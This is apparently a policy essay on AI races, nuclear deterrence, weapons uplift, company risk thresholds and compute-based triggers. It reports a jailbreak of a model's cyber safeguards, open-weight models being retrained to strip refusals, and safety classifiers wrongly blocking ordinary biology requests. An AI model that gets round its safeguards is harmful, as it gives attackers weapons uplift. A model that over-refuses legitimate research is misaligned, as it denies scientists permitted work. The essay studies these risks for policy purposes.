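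Lalwani and Winter-Levy see three ways an attacker could defeat a second strike: destroying all the defender's weapons, cutting the communications through which leaders order a launch, or intercepting the missiles in flight. Submarines make the first especially hard because they hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites to find them, but the defender could respond with decoys, jamming and recordings of submarine noise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports the political scientist James Fearon's argument that such countermeasures could thwart even a superintelligence.

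The attacker also has to succeed against every target at once. Suppose a country has 100 launchers and submarines, and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99 to the power 100, or about 37%. Even at 99.9% per target, there is nearly a one-in-ten chance that something survives, and Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody can rehearse the attack against the real arsenal. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system's report of where every Chinese nuclear weapon was, and would stake the country on it.

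Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy a rival's entire arsenal. Many academics hold that destroying 90% of it achieves little, because the remaining 10% would be devastating. US policy has long given more weight to *damage limitation*, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that took this view might consider its advantage decisive long before its scientists could promise victory without retaliation, so rivals have reason to worry earlier.

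Pimpale (2026) makes the best case that AI could overcome deterrence, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. The attacker would have to prevent the victim from launching on warning, find the submarines and mobile launchers, destroy the silos, intercept any surviving missiles, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks deterrence has held until now more because these tasks were too expensive than because they were physically impossible, and expects AI to reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leading state could then afford dense constellations of radar satellites, fleets of underwater drones, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More precise missiles with smaller warheads might reduce the expected deaths from millions to tens of thousands, a number that states have accepted in other wars.

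The argument depends on the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side spends on an extra weapon with what the other spends to neutralise it. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the defence loses. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the defence would win easily. But that would be a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale forecasts a tenfold one, which would only make the two prices equal. A richer country could still win at equal prices by outspending its rival, though much less easily.

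Even a tenfold reduction looks ambitious on Pimpale's own figures. Research and overheads make up about 50% to 70% of spending at two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from parts and production. Pimpale's partial answer is that engineering and testing account for most of the price of many parts. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost a few thousand.

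These projects would also take years and be hard to hide. Other states would notice thousands of new satellites and could start building more launchers. Winter-Levy is more concerned about software that extracts better information from data a state already collects, because rivals might not know that anything had changed. During parts of the Cold War, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realised, although never well enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy's main question is whether AI turns into military advantage faster than threatened states can adapt. A fast enough acceleration could leave a rival's deterrent temporarily vulnerable.

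### How a lead grows

A small lead becomes a large one if the leader moves faster than the follower. Let *s* be the leader's pace divided by the follower's, and measure the gap *G* in months of the follower's progress: the time the follower would need, at its present pace, to reach the point where the leader is now. Each month the leader advances by *s* of these months and the follower by one, so a gap that starts at *G*₀ becomes, after *t* months,

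$$G(t) = G_0 + (s-1)\,t$$

The table shows how a lead of three months changes.

| Leader's pace relative to the follower's | Start | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.5 times | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 9 |
| Twice | 3 | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| Ten times | 3 | 30 | 57 | 111 |

The difference in pace soon matters much more than the head start. Starting six months ahead instead of three would add three months to every figure in the table, whereas going from twice the follower's pace to ten times adds 48 months to the lead within half a year.

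The bottom row assumes that the follower never speeds up. Suppose instead that the leader became ten times faster by automating its research, and that the follower does the same when it reaches that point three months later. The leader is then 30 months ahead, measured at the old pace. Because both now move at the same speed, the gap stays at 30 months of old-pace progress, which takes the follower three calendar months to cover. The lead is decisive only if the leader can use that 30-month advantage to do something irreversible within those three months.

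### What closes the gap

Theft can be the fastest way to close a capability gap, because copying a model's weights immediately gives the thief an equally capable model. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, lists some warnings in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Somebody reportedly hacked OpenAI in 2023, and a Chinese national reportedly stole trade secrets from Google in 2024. In 2025 Anthropic claimed protection against sophisticated non-state attackers, but not against states. The United States might try theft too, since CNAS advises it to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI technology if China develops AGI first.

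During a rapid acceleration, a stolen model soon goes out of date. If the leader progresses ten times as fast as the follower, a follower that catches up by theft will, after one month, be behind by nine months of work at its own pace. To keep up, it has to steal repeatedly or use the stolen model to automate its own research.

Followers also copy methods by reading published papers, hiring people from the leading companies, and training their models on the outputs of stronger ones. Just knowing that an approach works spares them the leaders' failed experiments. Even states with no serious AI industry can use open-weight models, so they trail the frontier by at most the gap between open and closed models. Catching up in these ways becomes harder as leading companies keep more of their methods and models to themselves.

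A shortage of chips can slow the leader's experiments or limit the follower's use of whatever it copies. A follower with the leader's best model but a fifth of the leader's chips can run only about a fifth as many AI researchers. Delaney notes that China might therefore be unable to compete even with identical models. Export controls that deny chips to a rival help preserve a lead, but they also give the rival more reason to fear it.

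### How large the gaps are

Analysts usually measure the gap between countries by how much earlier an American model reached the best score a Chinese model has achieved. In April 2025 Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind. Around the start of 2026, Epoch AI used its capabilities index to calculate that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. A few months earlier it had put the best open-weight models about three months behind the best models of any kind. These averages mostly describe the years before the acceleration at Anthropic, so they are a weak guide to the gap at the end of 2026.

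A calendar lag also understates a widening gap. Suppose two countries each gain one index point a month and the leader is seven points, or seven months, ahead. The leader then doubles its pace while the follower's stays the same. A year later the leader is 19 points ahead, but it passed the follower's current score only nine and a half months earlier. The capability gap has nearly tripled, while the lag has risen by about a third.

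Gaps between companies are harder to express in months, because a new release can change the order. METR's October estimates, which offer an indirect measure, put the acceleration factor at 1.9 for Anthropic's models and 1.4 for all developers' models combined. Taken at face value, Anthropic's acceleration factor was about 1.36 times the field's. If Anthropic had started at the field's pace, its lead would grow by roughly four months a year. This estimate is very rough, because the larger group includes Anthropic and its earlier scores may have been too low.

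Public comparisons are out of date because they leave out models that companies keep for internal use, such as the two in Anthropic's August risk report. If the leader holds its best model back for four months and the follower releases its own immediately, a true lag of seven months looks like three. Chinese companies may hold models back too, so public scores could exaggerate the American lead. The bias may be largest when a lead is becoming dangerous, because a company that gains more from using a model in its own research than from selling it has less reason to release it. In August 2026, CNAS was still urging the US government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance of frontier systems.

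### Whether a few months can be decisive

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence would bring world domination, partly because the gap between countries in AI has been so small. From 2022 to 2025, capabilities advanced at what they call a digestible pace, with no sudden jump that left other countries far behind. They think China could probably steal an American model if it wanted to, and that nuclear states could protect their arsenals well enough to retaliate even after falling behind in AI.

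Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the size of the gap before an intelligence recursion is a poor predictor of its size afterwards. A country that automated AI research first might multiply its research effort so much that it reached superintelligence while its rivals were still at the earlier stage. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a similar argument in his influential 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), he writes that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", since it might separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

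Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a record of small gaps offers little reassurance, and the doubled pace at Anthropic in 2026 has already weakened the argument from steady progress. But their case requires more than a large research lead. A leader with three calendar months before its rival also accelerates can't fill the oceans with drones or launch tens of thousands of interceptors in that time, however good its designs are, so it would have to make the lead last. One way, which Delaney mentions, is to interfere with the rival's AI development. A cyberattack needs no new factories, so this may be the quickest way to turn a lead of months into a lasting one. A rival worried about dominance therefore has reason to watch for attacks on its own AI projects as well as for new weapons.

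### When states attack over a shift in power

RAND's study of preventive attack gives reasons to expect restraint. Burdette and Demelash considered three scenarios in which the pursuit of AGI might lead to war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. Their framework has four variables, which Clark's newsletter Import AI quotes from the later version of the study:

- what kind of shift in power the state expects;
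- how well different ways of attacking would work;
- what they would cost;
- whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable anyway.

A state is most likely to attack when it expects a large shift in power that will leave it at the mercy of a hostile rival, and when force looks like an effective way to stop that shift at an acceptable risk. The second condition fits AI poorly, because a strike might not end the programme and the target state may have nuclear weapons.

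*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the later version of the study, finds that an attack is relatively more likely when a state already has a monopoly on AGI and wants to preserve it. This is the study's most surprising finding, because under MAIM the attacker is the follower. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI knows what the technology can do, while a state trying to prevent the first AGI would be risking war over something nobody has seen. The leader may also have better weapons by then.

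The US nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 is a partial counterexample, because the United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. Winter-Levy says American leaders doubted that the public would tolerate such a strike and did not want to start another war. Hendrycks and Khoja worry more about states with weak AI programmes. Russia, for example, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

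Belief matters as much as capability in all these cases. According to the RAND study, an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit for whoever gets there first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a similar pattern in RAND's exercises with policy experts. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal procedures. Import AI draws a dilemma from the RAND study, which is that warnings about decisive advantage could make leaders take the danger seriously but also make them more likely to attack.

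### Acting on a forecast

When the Soviet Union secretly tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust from the explosion on paper filters. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior American officials still refused to believe their nuclear monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. According to the essay, AI is unlikely to have an equivalent of those filters. A decisive lead in AI involves no test explosion, and even the leader can't be sure that it could disarm a rival until it tries. If the attempt succeeds, the rival learns of the lead too late to respond.

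Other states would therefore have to act on a forecast. Patell and Guest list three things those states might be unsure of: whether AI can produce a decisive strategic advantage at all, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy them. Suppose a government puts the first at 50%, the second at 40% if the first is true, and the third at 50% if the first two are true. The combined risk is 10%. Some governments might start a war over that risk, while others might wait for better evidence. Brundage fears that in a crisis leaders could feel overwhelming pressure to strike first, even with incomplete information, because they may believe they have only weeks or months before a point of no return.

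The leader can influence this forecast by showing restraint. Patell and Guest suggest public promises, limits on who may authorise military uses of AI, and respect for other countries' sovereignty written into the instructions that govern a model's behaviour. Delaney's stricter proposal is a model that refuses to help overthrow foreign governments and blocks attempts to build a successor without that rule. No such commitment is fully reliable, because the gains from domination might far outweigh the consequences of breaking a promise, and whoever is in power when the advantage arrives may not want what their predecessors wanted. But while rivals remain uncertain, restraint only has to lower their fear below the level at which they would go to war, and only until they expect to catch up.

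A rival that waits for evidence may find that the gap grows too fast for it to respond. Suppose it decides to act when the leader is a year ahead. If the leader starts three months ahead and moves at ten times the rival's pace, it will be a year ahead after one month and 21 months ahead after two. Pimpale warns that sabotage or attacks aimed at the AI gap work only if they come early, before the leader has trained AI capable enough to keep it ahead. A trigger based on the difference in pace, rather than the size of the lead, would give the rival more time, but the rival would then be attacking over an acceleration that might have faded within months.

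## Help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons

The owner of a powerful model may have no wish to harm anybody, but the model can still help its customers, or a thief, to do so. Researchers call this help *uplift* and measure it by comparison:

$$\text{uplift} = P(\text{success with the AI}) - P(\text{success without it})$$

Both probabilities refer to a particular kind of person attempting a particular task. A student whose chance of success is 1% with a search engine and textbooks, and 4% with a model's help, gains 3 percentage points. A specialist who would succeed 60% of the time either way gains nothing from the same model. Some researchers report a ratio instead of a difference, which can make the same result look more alarming, because the student's chance has quadrupled even though it is still only 4%.

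The choice of baseline matters just as much. Suppose that five successive models each add 4 percentage points to one person's chance of success. Testers who compare each model only with its predecessor will never find more than 4 points of uplift, even though the five models together added 20. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For the most advanced kind of weapons help, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the example of a comparison with a world that has only the best models of 2023.

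### From uplift to expected harm

Uplift alone does not show how dangerous a model is. A rough estimate of the harm also needs the number of attempts and the deaths that each success would cause:

$$\text{added deaths a year} = \text{attempts a year} \times \text{uplift} \times \text{deaths per success}$$

All the numbers below are invented.

| Illustrative case | Attempts a year | Uplift (percentage points) | Deaths per success | Added deaths a year |
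|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Ten times the attempts | 20 | 1 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Ten times the uplift | 2 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| A hundred times the deaths | 2 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |
| Low on all three | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 0.2 |
| High on all three | 20 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

The last two rows of the table differ by a factor of ten million. A tenfold error in any of the three inputs produces a tenfold error in the answer, and experiments can measure only one of them, the uplift. The other two depend on how many people want to cause mass death and how well hospitals and governments would respond, and there are few past cases to learn from.

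The formula also assumes that AI leaves the number of attempts unchanged. Suppose a model doubles the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and people who would once have given up now try, so attempts rise from two a year to four. Expected deaths then rise from 200 a year to 800. That increase of 600 is three times the 200 the formula gives.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes two ways to decide when a model is too dangerous. A *capability threshold* is a specified ability, such as giving a novice workable instructions for a weapon, while a *risk threshold* is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm.

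Other industries use numerical risk thresholds. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a plant's annual risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, because testing what a model does is far easier than estimating how many people it will kill. Koessler and colleagues accept this for now but want risk thresholds to help set the capability thresholds. A regulator or company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and then find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit.

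With the starting case above, a limit of 100 added deaths a year would allow an uplift of half a percentage point, since 100 divided by 2 × 10,000 is 0.005. If each success killed 1,000 people instead of 10,000, the same limit would allow 5 points. The calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, but whoever sets the threshold has to state them. Koessler and colleagues found that companies focused mostly on whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

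They also see drawbacks. A company that has to stay under a risk limit has a reason to produce low estimates, and somebody has to decide how many expected deaths a model's benefits are worth. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to make that decision.

### The Berkeley recommendations

The most detailed attempt to attach numbers to this trigger comes from the University of California, Berkeley. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a model poses an intolerable risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack if, at any relevant stage of the attack, it does one of the following:

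- raises the attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- raises the accuracy or completeness of the attack plan, or another key measure of its quality, by at least 25 points;
- brings a non-expert at least halfway to expert performance, provided the gain is at least 10 points.

If untrained people score 20% on a test and experts score 60%, a model that raises untrained people's score to 40% meets the halfway condition, even though the gain is only 20 percentage points.

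Thresholds this large are practical to test. If 5% of people succeed without AI, a trial needs a little over 30 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30%. Detecting a rise of half a percentage point, the limit derived above, would take about 31,000 people in each group. No company will run a trial that large, so a threshold strict enough for the worst weapons may be impossible to check by experiment.

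The 25-point threshold is more cautious if testers apply it to a single stage of an attack than if they apply it to the whole attack. If an attack has five independent stages, each with a 50% chance of success, its overall chance of success is about 3.1%. Raising one stage to 75% raises the overall chance to 4.7%, which adds about 300 expected deaths a year in the starting case. A 25-point rise in the overall chance would add 5,000.

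Raman and colleagues give no numerical threshold for cyberattacks. They consider a model an intolerable threat if it has enough expertise and ingenuity to help create novel or highly sophisticated attacks, or if it changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt. They suggest that a firm limit may need to come earlier for biological and chemical weapons, because physical defences usually take longer and cost more than software patches.

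Crossing one of their thresholds doesn't necessarily require a halt, since some may call only for stronger risk management. They cite a survey in which almost 97% of AI experts thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately after a breach. This finding doesn't establish when a halt would be right.

### Where the companies have drawn their lines

The leading companies' frameworks cover weapons alongside automated research. These are Anthropic's thresholds as of July 2026, and those that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published in 2025:

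| Company | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known weapons: significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one. Novel weapons: replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need | Tests reported separately from those for the weapons thresholds |
| OpenAI | "High": give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. "Critical": enable an expert to create a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process without people | "High": automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. "Critical": find and exploit serious flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
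| Google DeepMind | Give people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | Give enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Google DeepMind's wording is the closest to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it includes no number. Anthropic is more specific about novel weapons. It considers events at least as bad as COVID-19, and a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets the threshold if it can substitute for specialists of whom there are perhaps a few hundred in the world.

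### What tests and trials have found

Tests written by experts gave the first strong evidence that AI models have dangerous knowledge. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialities. But a test question states the problem, whereas a novice in a laboratory first has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it well enough for the model to help.

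Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices on computer-based work instead. The novices were given demanding problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, while others had only the internet. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline.

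The comparison with experts somewhat favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI. Even so, if those tests represent a stage of an attack, models from 2025 had probably already met the Berkeley group's halfway condition. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so a more skilled user could have got more from them.

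A laboratory trial gave a much less alarming result. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models with the companies' safety filters off (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the novices attempted tasks that together modelled the production of a virus, with no teacher or written procedures.

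Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The AI group did better on some individual tasks, most clearly on one where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

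Many people attributed the gap between the two trials to *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill gained through laboratory work. If that was the obstacle, better advice from a model would help little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reading the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They focused on one task whose first step was pure planning, which a computer can do.

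The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right. Only 12 (21%) finished the task, so laboratory skill looked like the main barrier. But the notebooks showed that only 29 people had a workable plan for their final attempt, and 41% of those succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made the same mistakes.

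If all 60 people who reached that step had started with a workable plan and succeeded at the same rate as those who did, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose the right plan may also have been better in the laboratory. But it still makes the trial poor evidence that current models can't help novices. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that inexperience is a weak defence, since the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills.

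Trials like this are also slow. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results six months later, and the reanalysis came out in November 2026. By then, companies had replaced the models several times. A developer that waited for a full laboratory trial before deciding whether its model had crossed a threshold would always be judging an old model.

### Safeguards for a risk that nobody could rule out

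Companies have therefore acted without proof that a model is dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed its weapons threshold. In one of its trials, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with the model's help and 25% with only the internet. The 38-point difference exceeds the Berkeley group's threshold for attack plans, though Anthropic's trial was very small. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier studies of this kind had about 8 to 10 participants.

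OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025. It treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability as a precaution, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Google also added protections that year when a model came close to its threshold.

Under this approach, the developer has to show that the model is safe, and doubt is enough to trigger the safeguards. That is reasonable because the safeguards are fairly cheap and the developer can reverse them. Anthropic's safeguards include *classifiers* (separate programs that screen questions and answers), exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the classifiers, and security against theft of the model.

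False alarms still cause problems, mostly for biologists. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked by Claude Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026. The company kept the blocks on work with obvious potential for misuse, such as virology and toxicology.

By 2026 the question had shifted from whether models could help with known weapons to whether they could help with novel ones. In June Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not meet the novel-weapons threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty".

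In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, shortly before it published the Mythos 5 assessment, saying that it wanted to track the danger more closely. A model now crosses the threshold only if it can replace a rare expert. Under the 2025 wording, a finding that a model significantly helped well-resourced attackers would have been hard to distinguish from a finding that it had crossed the threshold.

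*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams of specialists worked with Mythos 5.2, the newest model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for reports made with Opus 5.5, another Claude model. In a biology scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have done the task in the 16 hours available. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often mistook small variations on existing work for new ideas.

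Mowshowitz agreed that the model had not crossed the line but complained that nobody knew what score would have counted as crossing it. He also doubted that the method would identify the first truly dangerous model in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the decision on Mythos 5.1, also notes that the evidence depends heavily on exercises with human participants, which are slow and hard to repeat.

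Competition could weaken these safeguards, because a company that blocks requests may lose customers to one that does not. In its earlier policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. Its 2026 policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic still promises to maintain some measures regardless of its competitors, including the protections against known weapons.

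### Restricted release of cyber models

Cyber capability is harder to handle with filters alone, because defenders need much the same help as attackers. A company looking for flaws in its own software has to ask the questions an intruder would ask. In 2026 Anthropic responded by releasing the same model in two versions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations must apply for access through verification programmes.

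Mythos 5 scored far above Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as turning software flaws into working attacks, though only modestly above the earlier Mythos Preview. Restricting such a model gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable tool. The restriction helps less when software is old or its owners are slow to install patches.

A US government directive in June 2026 showed how quickly a state can impose its own restrictions. Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply quickly only by switching both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It understood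 that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around Fable's safeguards.

Anthropic objected that the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It was arguing, in effect, that the jailbreak gave no uplift over those models. It also said that testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of cyber tasks. But it conceded that probably no model could resist every jailbreak.

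Customers got Fable back on 1 July, about three weeks after the directive, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, reported that the government had still not given its reasons, and traced the restrictions to the Pentagon's earlier decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The episode is therefore a doubtful example of a government responding to a measured capability. It does show that a state can cut off access to a model within hours if the company is under its jurisdiction, without damaging a data centre or ending the project. But neither Anthropic nor its competitors could learn what to avoid, because the government had published no threshold.

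### Does uplift justify stopping a project?

Most people who study this danger want safeguards, restricted access and better public defences. In response to scientists showing that AI could help to produce new viruses, Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, calls for several layers of defence to be in place before anyone proves that AI-enabled weapons work. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose sabotage only against a rival's bid for superintelligence. To keep dangerous AI from terrorists, they rely mainly on controlling chips, protecting model weights and building safeguards into models.

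Raman and colleagues come closer to supporting coercion. They hold that no benefit can justify an intolerable risk, and they want regulators to set the limits because companies have not shown that they can police themselves. The IDAIS scientists' red line on weapons of mass destruction is similarly absolute. But a developer could comply with either position with strong enough safeguards, so both would support stopping a project mainly when the safeguards failed or the developer refused to add them.

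That seems the right place to draw the line, as long as someone checks the safeguards. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models with safeguards. Those models date from 2025, and Anthropic reports that Fable's protections are much more effective than any earlier ones. But a company's assurance is weak evidence for a government deciding whether to intervene.

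This trigger has a timing advantage over automated research because the developer can test a finished model for weapons capability before releasing it, and can invite a government institute to do the same. Outsiders without an invitation learn much less. A foreign government can buy access to Fable, but the safeguards that protect the public also hide what the underlying model can do. To find out, it would have to obtain Mythos or trust Anthropic's account of it. Outsiders also depend on the company to learn about actual misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for worrying biological research. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that the company blocked them even though no law required it to.

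### When the weights are public

All these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the weights. Once the developer publishes them, anyone can run the model without its filters and retrain it to remove its refusals. The developer can no longer see suspicious requests or close accounts. Anyone who steals the weights gains the same freedom, possibly without anyone noticing.

Uplift that is tolerable behind safeguards may be intolerable in an open model. Raman and colleagues want an especially cautious safety margin before an open release, because later retraining may add abilities that the original tests did not find. So testers should try to remove the safeguards and improve the model themselves before the developer publishes it.

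Open models also limit how long restrictions on closed ones can help. They have trailed the most capable models by months, so an ability that Anthropic restricts to vetted users this year may be available to everyone next year. The delay does little good unless governments use it to screen orders for dangerous biological materials, stockpile medical supplies and patch critical software.

An open release cannot be undone once the model is published, so a government that first learns of the danger from the published model has no warning time. It would need to see the test results before the release, which is difficult if the developer is in another country and has no duty to share them.

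## Earlier triggers: computing power, chips and research activity

Outsiders can't see what a company's next model will be able to do, and the company itself can't be sure until it has trained and tested it. What goes into training is much easier to see, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips, a building to hold them and a great deal of electricity. Few companies can supply the chips. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

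For this reason Abecassis, in MIRI's essay on MAIM, preferred red lines that other states could monitor at this stage. Abecassis and the other MIRI researchers who drafted the agreement would rather limit what a model can do, but they use computing power as a proxy because it is fairly easy to measure. They also want to act before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards inspectors would have to control everyone who could run it as well as everyone who might train another.

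### How to count training compute

Training compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) gives a formula for estimating it from hardware:

$$C = N \times H \times U \times L$$

*N* is the number of chips, *H* is the most operations one chip can do in a second, *U* is the share of that maximum it achieves in practice, and *L* is the length of the run in seconds.

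Suppose a company trains a model on 3,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips for 80 days, or about 6.9 million seconds. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission's own examples assume that chips achieve half their maximum:

$$3{,}000 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.5 \times (6.91 \times 10^{6}) \approx 1.03 \times 10^{25}$$

The EU's strictest duties for AI models begin at 10²⁵ training operations. A regulator can check the figure given for a model against its design, because training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (word fragment) of training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 8.5 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8.5 × 10¹²), or about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just above the EU threshold.

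Near a threshold, a small error can change whether a run counts as above it. If the chips achieved 48% of their maximum instead of 50%, the run would fall below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true total in this example could be from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10²⁵. A foreign government that had only counted the chips would know much less, since it would have to guess how long they ran, how efficiently, and whether they were all training the same model.

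Regulators also have to decide which operations to count. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that generates 100 private samples of training data and keeps the best 10 must count the computing power for all 100. It can leave out failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model used for *distillation*, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. Leaving out the parent matters because distillation can take little computing power. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of an early distilled model that kept 97% of its parent's capabilities using 3% of the computing power. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act can cover models never released publicly, so it may still apply to a parent model that the company keeps private.

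### Existing laws set off duties

Under current law, a company that crosses a threshold takes on duties but doesn't have to stop. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is as capable as the most advanced models and poses a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The company can argue that its model doesn't belong in this category, and the Commission can add a model to the category even if it used less computing power.

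These duties became enforceable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also require a company to recall a model, depending on what it finds. The number of operations only determines which models the Commission examines closely.

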